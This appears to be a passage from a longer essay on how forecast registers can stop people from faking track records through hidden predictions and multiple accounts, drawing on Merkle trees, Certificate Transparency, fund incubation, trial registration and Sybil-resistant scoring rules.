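Timestamps may be more vulnerable than hashes. Some timestamping services sign with elliptic curves, and anyone who could forge such a signature could backdate a forecast to before the event. A register can guard against this by also publishing its hashes in print, and by having a service that uses post-quantum signatures re-stamp old entries before the original signatures become forgeable. It could also ask for both a SHA-256 and a SHA3-256 hash of every file, so that a cheat would need two files that collide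 under both functions.

### Four hashes and one opened file

Even with perfect cryptography, a forecaster can appear to have foreseen two events, such as whether the government wins an election and whether share prices rise in the month after it. The forecaster writes four files, one for each combination of outcomes, and gives each a random string, a hash and a genuine timestamp. When the results are in, the forecaster reveals the correct file and doesn't mention the other three.

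Anyone who checks the opened file will find that the hash matches and the date is right. The other three hashes are meaningless strings, and if the forecaster posted them on different sites, readers may not know who posted them.

Lumley (2014) described this gap in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, a post about the @FifNdhs account published the day after the World Cup final. Twitter can prove that someone made a prediction, but not that they didn't also make a different one. Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, wrote that a dated post is still good evidence if many people shared it before the event, or if what it describes is extremely improbable on its own. A tweet predicting Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semifinal would have deserved attention, unlike one predicting a goal by Götze.

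Neither exception helps much with sealed forecasts. People can't share a forecast that they can't read, although a forecaster could publicize one hash in advance and ask to be judged on it. Improbable predictions also become easy to fake, because an ordinary computer can seal a billion files in a few minutes, enough for every possible set of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions.

The forecaster can commit to a billion files by publishing a single hash. A program can join the files' hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then do the same with the results, until only one hash is left after 30 rounds. To reveal one of the files later, the forecaster publishes it along with the 30 other hashes needed to recalculate the final hash.

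Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree, and timestamping services use it to stamp many customers' files at once. A perfect run of 30 is hard to fake even with free accounts, but a swindler could do it in an afternoon with a Merkle tree. A register can prevent this by accepting only forecasts in a fixed format and checking, when a forecast is opened, that the registered hash comes directly from one readable file.

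### Rules for forecasts that stay sealed

The operator of a register can't read the other three files, but can make sure readers know they exist and discourage the forecaster from hiding them.

A forecast registry can start by forbidding deletion. George, a pseudonymous developer who works in AI, did this on Sealed, a free prediction site. A user writes a public teaser, a hidden claim and a date for revealing it. The site adds a random number to the claim, publishes the SHA-256 hash of the two together and keeps an encrypted copy of the text. Users can't edit or delete a claim after sealing it. George chose this rule to stop people from making many similar claims and removing the failures.

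George also considered letting users delete claims within a time window, or keeping the date and teaser of a deleted claim visible. A one-hour window would do little harm to a forecast of next year's election, but it would ruin a forecast of a football match if the window were still open when the match ended. Keeping the date and teaser visible is better, since readers can at least count the deletions.

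If forecasters can't delete files, readers can see from the serial numbers that the forecaster with four files has opened only one. They still can't tell whether the other three forecasts were wrong or are about events that haven't happened yet, so the closing dates should be public.

Sealed goes further by opening every claim automatically on the chosen date. The site decrypts its copy, checks the text against the hash, and publishes the claim and the random number so that anyone can repeat the check. All four files would then appear together.

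However, forecasters shouldn't be free to choose the opening date. If they keep their own random strings, a swindler could set all four files to open in 2090 and then reveal only the correct one early. It would be safer for the register to set every file to open shortly after the outcome is due.

A register that holds only hashes can't open the forecasts itself, so it has to give forecasters a reason to open them. It can count every forecast still sealed after the deadline as a failure, and the penalty has to be severe. Suppose someone with no skill says 90%, for or against, on a long list of even-odds events. Half the forecasts are right and get a Brier score of 0.01, and the other half are wrong and get 0.81. The average over all of them is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%.

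If the register ignores unopened forecasts, this person can leave every miss sealed and report an average of 0.01, which is nearly perfect. If it scores them as 50% forecasts, the average is 0.13, which still looks very good. But if each unopened forecast scores 1, the worst possible score, the average rises to 0.505, and a forecaster never gains by leaving one sealed. The person with four files would score 1 on each of the three they left sealed, so their average would be 0.75 even if the one they opened scored 0.

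This rule will sometimes punish honest people. A forecaster may lose the random string, a text editor may add a blank line to the file and change its hash, or an employer may forbid publication. The register still can't accept excuses case by case, because people could then claim to have lost the forecasts that turned out wrong. It can offer to store a backup copy, and if the event is cancelled, it can void the question for everyone.

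### Trusting the operator

Storing readable copies, or encrypted copies with the key, creates a different problem, because the operator can read forecasts early. Sealed's server receives each claim as readable text and then encrypts it. The OpenAI service that screens claims for harmful content also receives the readable text. George reports being the one person who could decrypt claims before their date, though doing so would leave traces in the system's logs. Early access may not matter for a forecast about a football match, but an operator could trade on a sealed forecast about a company's shares.

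Readers also have to trust the site's operator. The hash covers only the random number and the text of the claim, so readers rely on the site's database for the author and date. If no outsider has a copy of the hash, the operator could replace or delete both the claim and its hash.

George considered having users hold their own keys, but then the site couldn't open claims without their help. Timed-release encryption would solve this by keeping a text unreadable to everyone until a set date, but George judged it too immature to use. A register could instead split the key among five independent organisations so that any three together could open the forecasts. A dishonest operator would then need two accomplices to read anything early.

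### One log for everyone

An operator who controls the database can also show different people different versions of it, as the split-audience scam requires. Website security has a well-tested defence against this, called Certificate Transparency. Browsers rely on certificates, files in which a company vouches that a website is genuine. After hackers obtained false certificates for Google and other sites in 2011, Google engineers designed a system of public logs that record certificates as companies issue them. Chrome and several other browsers now reject new certificates that aren't in the logs.

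These logs are append-only, which means the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs and publishes the top hash. Any change to an old entry would change that hash. To prove that a log of a million forecasts includes a particular one, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes. A similarly short proof shows that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's.

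Suppose people ignored any tip that wasn't in such a log under the sender's name. A swindler writing to 1,024 addresses would have to register both a "yes" and a "no" for each of the ten events. After receiving ten correct letters, the last recipient could look up the sender and find 20 forecasts, half of them wrong. If the swindler had sealed them, the recipient would still see 20 hashes for ten questions, which is almost as revealing.

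The swindler might get around this by bribing the log's operator to show each recipient a version with only the forecasts in that person's letters. Every version would look complete, but each would have a different top hash. The recipients are strangers and would probably never compare hashes, so somebody else has to. Universities, newspapers or rival registers could each fetch the top hash every hour and publish it, and a recipient's software could check its own hash against theirs. Two different signed hashes for a log of the same length would prove that the operator had cheated.

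Readers also need to agree on one log, or on a set of logs that they always search together. Otherwise a forecaster can register "yes" in one and "no" in another, and neither log alone will show the contradiction.

Comparing copies does not stop one person from using many names. Someone who controls 1,024 names can register one forecast per question under each, open them all on time and leave no gaps in the serial numbers. Certificate Transparency works partly because website owners can search the logs for their site's name and notice certificates they never requested. Forecast registration has no similar check, because when "Harbor Macro" and "The Old Tanker Hand" answer the same ten questions, only the controller knows that they are the same person.

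A complete log at least shows readers the maximum number of identities a controller could have used, because it includes the ones that forecast badly. If 3,000 names answered the same 19 even-odds questions, a controller used at most 3,000 identities, and the chance that guesswork would give any of them a perfect record is less than 1%.

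## Disclosing every forecast, including the failures

The owner of Harbor Macro could register every forecast on time and still advertise that account's record without mentioning their 99 other accounts in the same log. Full disclosure means that whoever controls the accounts publishes every forecast from all of them on a stated set of questions, including the failed and abandoned ones.

If forecasters must disclose every forecast, including the failures, a swindler can no longer deceive people using only true statements. Someone who signs "these are all my forecasts on these questions" while hiding accounts is lying, and a signed lie is much easier to prove and punish than a misleading omission.

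### What the controller has to list

Suppose an account named Harbor Macro has correctly predicted nine of ten even-odds events. Its owner opened 100 accounts, posted guesses from each and closed every account after its second wrong guess, so only Harbor Macro is left.

| Item | What the owner files |
|---|---|
| Identities | 100 accounts with their opening and closing dates, 99 of them closed |
| Questions | Ten questions and 398 forecasts, of which 199 were right |
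| Retired versions | Three earlier prompts, with the dates when each account switched |
| Selection rule | "The last account with fewer than two mistakes" |

The second row exposes the scam, because the accounts together were right exactly half the time. The first row lets a reader recalculate how likely such a record is by luck. One guesser has about a 1 in 93 chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, but the chance that at least one of 100 guessers does so is 66%.

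The list has to include every question that any of the accounts forecast on. Otherwise the owner could drop a whole subject on which the accounts did badly. The list should also give the odds at the time of each forecast, so that readers can spot a record made up of safe favorites.

Retired versions include any that the controller ran privately on the same live questions. Tests on past questions are harder to police because a developer can repeat one a thousand times in an afternoon and leave no trace. A register would do better to exclude these tests from the track record.

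A controller can state the selection rule in one sentence, along with the date they adopted it. "Our only account since January" and "the best of our 100 accounts on December 31" may both be true, but the second calls for much more skepticism. A controller who names one main account before the first question gets the most credit. Readers can then judge that account as if it were the only one, however many others the controller runs, because the controller chose it before seeing any results.

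Anyone else who promotes a record should make the same disclosure. For example, a forecasting site with 1,000 forecasters that puts its top performer on the front page should write "best of 1,000" next to the name.

### Who files, and what happens to missing entries

The controller files the disclosure, or if an AI agent runs the accounts, the operator does. The register can fill in most of it from its own log. The controller then adds anything missing from the log, such as accounts on other sites, companies with the same owner and private runs. Each identity should go on the list before its first forecast, because a controller who files at the end of the year already knows which accounts did badly and can leave them out.

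If a missing account turns up later, the register should add its forecasts to the controller's total and mark the advertised record as incomplete, so readers know they can't trust the count of identities. An honest firm that forgot an old test account would be mildly embarrassed, but could resolve the matter by filing a correction.

A disclosure rule alone won't deter a swindler, because full disclosure would make the swindler's record worthless. Suppose hiding the losing accounts brings in $100,000 and the register has a 10% chance of finding them. Even if discovery wipes out the gain, the swindler expects to make $90,000. The fine would have to exceed $900,000 to make hiding unprofitable. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a fine of just over $100,000 would be enough. The rule therefore depends heavily on identity binding, which makes hidden accounts easier to find. Without it, the rule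 will mostly restrain people who have a license or a good name to lose.

### The funds that investors never saw

Mutual fund incubation shows how a track record can mislead when firms don't have to disclose their failures alongside their successes. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. Once opened to the public, the incubated funds attracted more money than other funds, but their advantage had disappeared.

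Fund companies had incubated almost 25% of the new funds in a study covering 1996 to 2005, according to Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*. One firm started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its performance afterward was mediocre.

Gibson and Finke (2014), in *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, found much the same pattern in 1,698 US stock funds, 23% of which had been incubated. The incubated funds earned an average of 0.55% a month before they opened to the public and 0.37% afterward.

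*Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009), a companion paper, also covers the losers. Its sample contained 172 incubated funds that companies opened to the public and 55 that they closed. The opened funds had returned an average of 1.31% a month and the closed ones 0.18%, a gap of more than 13 percentage points a year. The two groups did not differ significantly after adjustment for risk, although only 20 of the closed funds had the full year of data that the main adjustments required. The companies seem to have chosen which funds to open by raw return, which many investors look at. A forecaster who advertises a hit rate built on heavy favorites also takes advantage of people's habit of looking at unadjusted results.

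US rules required the closed funds' histories to stay in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Evans reconstructed some of the returns from those. But someone reading an advertisement for a successful fund would hardly have searched the semiannual filings of funds they had never heard of, so a forecasting register has to show the failures on the same page as the success.

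Incubation selects much less strongly than the scam does. Companies released about three-quarters of the funds in the sample to the public. If they had chosen the best three-quarters purely by return, luck would have raised the average of the released funds by only 0.4 standard deviations, whereas the best of 1,000 guessers lands more than three standard deviations above the mean. Companies also don't always choose the best performers. *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) found that many of the released funds had done badly in incubation, and that companies tended to release such funds in categories that were attracting a lot of money.

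Returns also fall after a fund opens for reasons other than luck. *Star Creation*, a law article on incubation, points out that some companies subsidized their funds during incubation and stopped once the public could buy them. So the 3.5% can't be used to estimate how far a lucky forecasting account will fall. An account that won by guessing should lose its whole advantage.

Evans found that researchers can correct for the problem simply by ignoring a fund's returns from before it had a ticker symbol, the code the public uses to look it up. When a controller discloses nothing, readers of forecasts can similarly ignore every forecast from before the controller began to promote the account.

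Experts disagree about whether to regulate incubation. *Star Creation* calls for more disclosure or an outright ban. In the Darden School of Business article, Evans says it is better to teach investors which numbers to look at. The article also reports that some managers have since moved their incubation to hedge funds and other private vehicles. Similarly, a forecasting rule that covered only public accounts would probably push swindlers toward private newsletters.

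### Rules for advertising investment results

Finance comes closest to full disclosure with the composite rule in the Global Investment Performance Standards, a voluntary code for investment firms published by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. A composite is a group of accounts that a firm manages with the same strategy. A firm that claims to follow the standards must put every fee-paying account it has discretion over into at least one composite. When a client leaves, the account's past results stay in the composite. The firm can't show a prospective client only its luckiest account, because it has to report the whole group.

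A forecasting register could borrow this rule almost unchanged by treating all accounts with one controller and one method as a single composite. But the rule doesn't stop a firm with 50 strategies from advertising the best of its 50 composites. The standards therefore require the firm to keep a list of all its composites, including those it ended in the past five years, but it only has to give the list to prospective clients who ask. Firms can also leave accounts that pay no fee out of their composites, and a fund that a company incubates with its own money may pay none.

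The SEC's marketing rule, adopted in December 2020, requires the investment advisers it covers to present their results in a fair and balanced way. An adviser who advertises the results of similar portfolios must include all of them, unless leaving some out doesn't make the results look materially better. Separate rules cover advertisements for mutual funds.

The marketing rule replaced one from 1961 that fits forecasting even better. Under the old rule, an adviser who advertised profitable past recommendations had to provide, or offer to provide, a list of all recommendations from at least the past year. This directly addresses the version of the scam that relies on hidden forecasts. The newer "fair and balanced" standard is more flexible but leaves more room for dispute, so a register with thousands of anonymous accounts would be better off requiring the full list.

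Both sets of rules depend on someone knowing which accounts a firm manages. Clients receive statements, custodians hold the money, and regulators can inspect the books. A person who makes guesses using 100 free accounts leaves no such records.

### Clinical trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that tested drugs and supplements against heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

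Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but they had registered all of the later ones. Registration required them to declare a primary outcome in advance, which works like a forecaster naming a main account. A heart trial can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width, and without a declaration, researchers can lead with whichever one improved.

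Researchers could have done this in many of the later trials. In 12 of the 25, they found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If those 12 don't overlap with the two successes, researchers could have announced a positive result in 14 trials (56%), almost exactly the old rate. Some of these benefits may have been real, but with enough measures, one will often look significant by chance, as in the AI agents' analyses of the invented employment program.

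The comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because every registered trial was also a later one. Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies had contributed money or medicine to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed results toward success. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer good drugs to test. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but how much is unclear.

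Even large trials can go unreported. Kaplan and Irvin found that 10 of the 84 trials they checked had never published a main paper. Since 2007, US law has required many trials to post their results and allowed fines for those that don't. When Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked in 2020, only 41% of the trials had met the one-year deadline, and regulators hadn't fined anyone.

Researchers also change which outcomes they report after registering them. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their original plans. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors and reviewers could have checked the plans, but apparently few did.

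This part should be easier for forecasting. Comparing a medical paper with its plan takes hours of expert reading, but a program can match a list of forecasts against a log in seconds. Finding undeclared attempts is much harder. Each trial in Kaplan and Irvin's study cost more than $500,000 a year and involved hospitals and patients, so running one in secret would have been difficult, whereas a forecasting account can cost a dollar.

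Medical journals also acted as gatekeepers. Since 2005, the leading ones have refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance, and researchers need to publish in them for their careers. Forecasting has no equivalent gatekeeper, although prize contests and newsletter platforms could refuse to promote anyone who hasn't filed a disclosure.

### Paying for coin-flip predictions

An accurate disclosure helps only if people take it into account. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested how people respond to a lucky streak when they know the events are random. In Thailand and Singapore, 378 students bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins and took turns flipping them, to rule out a rigged coin.

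Each student had five numbered envelopes taped to the desk, each containing a prediction for one coin flip. Before a flip, a student could pay 10 tokens to open that round's envelope. Those who didn't pay could open it for free afterward to see whether the prediction had been right. Powdthavee and Riyanto had split the predictions in the same way as the letters in the stock-tip scam. They told the students nothing about where the predictions came from.

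The main analysis leaves out 55 students who bought the first prediction, before seeing any results. Among the rest, about 9% of those who had seen one correct prediction paid for the next, rising to 43% after four correct predictions. Only 1% to 4% of students who had seen both right and wrong predictions paid. Students who did well on a probability test were no less susceptible to a streak than the others. When asked why they paid, buyers who had seen a perfect streak mostly said that the earlier predictions had been correct.

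The 43% represents ten people at most, because only 23 of the 378 students received four correct predictions. Buying was also less foolish than it looks. For someone who bets 50 tokens at even odds, a 10-token prediction pays for itself if it is right more than 60% of the time. After four correct predictions in a row, it isn't absurd to suspect that the experimenters had somehow made the predictions infallible, and a student who thought there was a 20% chance of this would expect to break even.

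### Telling buyers how the predictions were split

A follow-up experiment removed that excuse for some of the participants. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the coin flips with 750 students in Singapore. Before the first bet, about half of them saw a diagram showing how the experimenters had divided the predictions among the envelopes. Separately, about half could get a prediction by donating the 10-point fee to the charity CARE International instead of paying the experimenters, so there were four groups.

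| Share who got the next prediction | Paid, no explanation | Paid, with explanation | Donated, no explanation | Donated, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After three correct predictions | 27% | 12% | 68% | 32% |
| After four correct predictions | 36% | 16% | 90% | 46% |

Powdthavee and colleagues also estimated the effect of a streak after adjusting for differences between students. They compared each group with students who paid, had no explanation and had seen mixed predictions. After three correct predictions, students without an explanation were 18 percentage points more likely to pay than this baseline, and students with one were 6 points more likely. After four, the figures were 25 and 9 points. The explanation made no visible difference after only two correct predictions, when the figures were 16 points without it and 19 with it.

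The explanation probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show it clearly. Only 44 of the 750 students saw four correct predictions, or about 11 in each group. The 36% and 16% in the table are consistent with 4 buyers out of 11 and 2 out of 12. In the adjusted estimates, the explanation reduced the effect of a four-prediction streak by 15 points, but the margin of error runs from a 51-point reduction to a 20-point increase. These numbers are too uncertain to justify the claim in the paper's summary that transparency reduced belief in the streak.

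Even donors who had been told how the envelopes worked were 35 percentage points more likely than the baseline group to get a fifth prediction after four correct ones. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that donors hoped a good deed would keep their luck going, which psychologists call karmic investment. If so, learning that the streak was pure luck wouldn't remove their reason to donate, and might strengthen it.

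A streak might also have made students feel generous or indebted. But Powdthavee and colleagues point out that donors tended to follow the predictions and bet more on them, which generosity alone doesn't explain.

They conclude that donating weakened the effect of the explanation. This is less clear from the percentages, because the explanation cut the share who wanted a fifth prediction roughly in half in both groups, from 36% to 16% among payers and from 90% to 46% among donors. Many informed students still chose to donate mainly because so many were willing to donate in the first place. Either way, a tipster who promises part of the proceeds to charity could probably keep customers who have read the disclosure.

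These students risked about 20 Singapore cents at a time, using money from the experimenters, so people spending their savings may pay closer attention. The explanation also described the method only in general, before the first flip, and didn't show the failed envelopes next to the successful ones, as a register would. A line such as "9 of 10 right, best of 100 accounts with the same owner, 199 of 398 right overall" may work better than a diagram because it is more specific and appears where the reader is already looking, but neither experiment tested this.

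### Trade secrets, volume and honest experiments

Most of the filing doesn't give away a forecaster's methods, although forecasters who make a living from their methods will object that full disclosure does. The filing lists what an account predicted and when, but not the prompt, data or code behind the prediction. Version labels can be as uninformative as "version 7". Forecasts can stay sealed until the outcome is known, although the number of accounts should be public from the start. Drug companies also have secrets to protect, and they still supported trials with publicly declared outcomes.

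The objection is stronger for trading firms, because a rival with thousands of a firm's dated forecasts could train a model to imitate it. A trading firm could show the full list to an independent auditor and publish only the number of identities, the total score and the selection rule. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, and a hobbyist couldn't afford to hire one.

A controller with 1,000 personas that each answer 100 questions has 100,000 forecasts to disclose. They fit in a file of about ten megabytes, which is easy to store but too long for most people to read. The register therefore has to calculate the summary itself, in the same format for every controller. If controllers wrote their own summaries, they could hide a bad year in the middle of a long table or pad the total with easy questions. The full file still has to be available, because a journalist or a rival may want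 to check it.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that developers could be penalized for experimenting, but the statistical disadvantage is small. A careful developer may try 40 versions of a bot before finding a good one, and listing the 39 failures looks bad next to a competitor who tried once and got lucky. To keep the chance of passing by luck below 1%, a single version needs 7 correct calls in a row on even-odds questions, and the best of 40 versions needs 12. A developer whose bot really is good can make up the difference with a few more forecasts.

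A register can reduce the penalty further by letting developers mark accounts as experiments before any outcomes are known. The filing would still count these accounts, but their experimental forecasts could never appear in an advertised record. If a developer later decides to promote one, its public record starts from zero on that day. Developers have a reason to label their experiments honestly, since they can try as many versions as they like and then name one as the main account. A swindler gains nothing from doing this, because an account's earlier lucky forecasts are left out of its public record.

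## Scoring and paying so that extra identities do not help

After a controller discloses all its accounts, the register's operators still have to decide what score to show for them, and contest organizers have to decide whom to pay. Some common scoring methods give people a reason to open more accounts, even if they don't plan to deceive anyone.

### One score for each controller

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. A register that uses Brier scores therefore seems safe from personas that exaggerate.

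But this guarantee is about the score a forecaster expects on average, and a swindler with two personas cares only about the better score. If one persona says 100% and the other says 0%, one gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the other gets 1. A leaderboard that ranks accounts separately puts the perfect persona at the top. If the leaderboard instead averages each controller's accounts, the pair scores 0.5 and ranks below an honest forecaster who says 50% and scores 0.25.

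The register could instead score the average of the two forecasts, which is also 50%, but then the controller would not be penalized for contradicting itself. Averaging the scores is a better default for a public register because it penalizes contradictory personas.

The register should first average a controller's scores on each question, then average across a fixed set of questions. Otherwise a controller can hide one account's bad scores by making easy forecasts with another. If one account averages 0.5 on 100 hard questions, a second could say 1% on 900 near-impossible events and bring the overall average down to about 0.06. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that even a forecaster with one account gains by choosing which questions to answer. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 gets a better average by skipping every question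 whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly.

Many sites subtract the crowd's score from the forecaster's, so that predicting a near-certainty earns almost no points. Sempere and Lawsen describe a Sybil attack on this rule, in which a forecaster creates puppet accounts that forecast badly on the same questions. This makes the crowd's score worse, so the main account looks better by comparison.

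An attacker can use puppets to look better than the crowd without knowing the answers. Suppose the attacker and nine other people each have a Brier score of 0.2 on a question. The attacker then adds ten puppets, five saying 0% and five saying 100%, whose scores average 0.5 whatever the outcome. The average score of everyone but the main account worsens from 0.2 to 0.36, so the main account appears to beat the crowd by 0.16. The other nine people get the same boost, so the attack works best on questions that the attacker's main rivals have skipped. Counting each controller only once in the crowd's average would greatly weaken the attack.

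### Contests with one winner

Most forecasting contests rank people by total score and give prizes to those at the top. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain why this rewards exaggeration, even by people with only one entry. For example, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report their true beliefs, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

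Contestants do think this way. Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, runs one every year on the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he had modeled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, who won prizes. Kaggle allowed two entries per person, so a contestant could also pick a different winner of a close game in each entry.

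Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 other players. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when misstating the uncertainty on two of the questions. Distorting the forecast on any one question helped much less in tournaments with more than about ten questions.

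More questions don't always make honest forecasting the best strategy, though. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, found that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being too cautious. Suppose one contestant knows that each event has a 90% chance, while the rest know nothing and say about 50%. With 32 or more events, the informed contestant is more likely to win by saying 70% every time than by staying close to 90%. The contestant gives up some expected accuracy to protect the lead against bad luck.

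Extra accounts help the weaker players most. In the simplest contest that Monroe and colleagues analyze, two players forecast one event, and only one of them knows which outcome is more likely. The uninformed player's best strategy is to pick 0% or 100% at random, while the informed player puts 100% on the likelier outcome. If that outcome has an 80% chance, the uninformed player wins 35% of the time, with ties broken at random.

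Now suppose the uninformed player has a second account and forecasts 0% with one and 100% with the other. If the likelier outcome happens, one account ties with the informed player and wins half the time. If the other outcome happens, the other account wins outright. The uninformed player's chance of winning is now 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%, which is higher than the informed player's. With ten events and 1,024 accounts, one for each possible combination of outcomes, one account is certain to have a perfect total, which nobody can beat.

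### A lottery and a crowd average

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without any randomness can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They propose a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, in which better forecasts earn better odds. For one event with *n* entries, and with each entry's score equal to 1 minus its Brier score, an entry's chance of winning is

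1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the other entries).

With several events, a contestant's chance of winning is the average of their chances for each event. This chance rises linearly with a proper score, so exaggerating forecasts no longer helps.

ELF removes most of the reason to make the accounts disagree, but opening more of them still raises the controller's chance of winning, because each one brings its own 1/*n*. If a controller and nine rivals are all equally accurate, the controller has a 10% chance with one entry, 53% with ten and 92% with 100. The extra entries help even if they are poor forecasts. If the nine rivals forecast 50% on an even-odds event, and the controller enters 0% from five accounts and 100% from another five, the controller still wins 46% of the time.

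ELF adapts an older payment rule in which each forecaster earns their own score minus the others' average. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, warn that such rules "encourage pseudonyms". They say the same of any scheme in which nobody can lose money, where an extra identity can only help its owner.

A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate entry becomes almost certain to win, so many bad accounts should eventually lose to one good forecaster. But this can take a very long time. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) found that the number of events ELF needs grows slightly faster than the number of entries, so a controller who adds many entries also makes the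 lottery less likely to pick the most accurate one. With 1,000 entries and 100 events, most entries win no lotteries, and the overall winner usually has two. A controller who owns 900 of those entries would win about 90% of the time if their entries were about as accurate as the rest.

WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd") avoids lotteries. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that a yes-or-no outcome is a noisy test of a probability. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score for a good forecast. WOMAC therefore compares each forecaster with the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants, typically the top 5% or so, and the forecaster closest to that average wins.

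Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two past contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, WOMAC scores on some questions predicted forecasters' accuracy on the others better than ordinary scores did.

WOMAC also works well against the crudest form of the many-names scam. Suppose that 1,000 honest entrants forecast 50% on ten even-odds events, and a swindler uses 1,024 accounts to submit every combination of 0% and 100% forecasts. The account with ten right would win an ordinary contest. Under WOMAC, the reference group would consist of about 56 of the swindler's accounts, those with at least eight right, and 45 honest entrants. On average, this group puts about 67% on the correct answers. The perfect account's forecasts of 100% differ from that average by more than 30 points, while the honest entrants' forecasts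 differ by less than 20, so an honest entrant wins.

Identical accounts are a bigger problem. WOMAC excludes an entry from the reference group used to judge it, but doesn't exclude the owner's other entries. Suppose a controller adds 60 copies of one forecast to a contest with 1,000 honest entrants, 20 of whom are more accurate than the copies. The top 5% has about 53 places, so the copies take at least 33 of them. Each copy is then judged largely against the other copies, and finishes ahead of an honest entrant who exactly matches the average of the top 20.

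For this to work, the shared forecast has to beat all but about 26 of the honest entrants, so that the copies form a majority of the reference group. A forecaster of average ability has about a 3% chance of that, compared with a 0.1% chance of coming first in an ordinary contest. The theory behind WOMAC assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, which isn't true of 60 copies. An organizer could fix this by leaving out all entries with the same controller, but that again requires knowing who controls each entry.

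Srinivasan and colleagues say they know of no meaningful competition that has ever used ELF or the later alternative to it.

### Stakes that gain nothing from being split

A contest can stop rewarding extra accounts by basing payouts on the money risked rather than the number of entries. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) developed such a rule, called weighted-score wagering, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*.

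Each person states a probability and puts up a stake. After the event, each forecast gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus its Brier score. Paying everyone their stake times their score would reward honesty, but somebody would have to supply the money. To make the contest pay for itself, the organizer charges every staked dollar the same amount. The charges have to add up to the payments, so the charge per dollar must be the total of all stakes times scores, divided by the total staked. That is the average score, weighted by stake, and so

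profit = stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score).

Suppose someone splits a $200 stake between two names that make the same forecast, putting $120 on one and $80 on the other. The weighted average doesn't change, because the same $200 still has the same score. Each name earns the same profit per dollar as before, so the owner's total profit is the same, and so is everyone else's. This holds for any number of names and any outcome.

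What if the names make different forecasts? Adding up the profits of all the names in a group gives

(group's stake × others' stake ÷ total stake) × (group's average score − others' average score).

Splitting a fixed amount of money among several names doesn't change the total stake or the other forecasters' scores. The owner can increase profit only by raising the names' average score. Because the scoring rule is proper, the owner expects the highest average when every name states the owner's true belief, so disagreement among the names lowers the expected profit.

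For example, suppose that a swindler's two names stake $100 each on opposite certainties, and an honest forecaster stakes $200 at 50%.

| Name | Forecast | Stake | Score | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swindler's lucky name | Certain, and right | $100 | 1 | +$37.50 |
| Swindler's unlucky name | Certain, and wrong | $100 | 0 | −$62.50 |
| Honest forecaster | 50% | $200 | 0.75 | +$25 |

The weighted average score is 0.625. The lucky name gains 0.375 per dollar and the unlucky one loses 0.625, so the swindler loses $25 overall, whichever way the event turns out. If both names had said 50%, the swindler would have broken even.

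The honest forecaster's $25 is also certain. Chen, Devanur and colleagues show in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that, whenever other people disagree under this rule, anyone can profit regardless of the outcome by betting on a suitable forecast between theirs. They treat this as a flaw, because it pays people who may know nothing, and they design rules that let the organizer keep the money. But it is useful against a swindler whose accounts contradict each other, because it pays honest forecasters to bet against those accounts.

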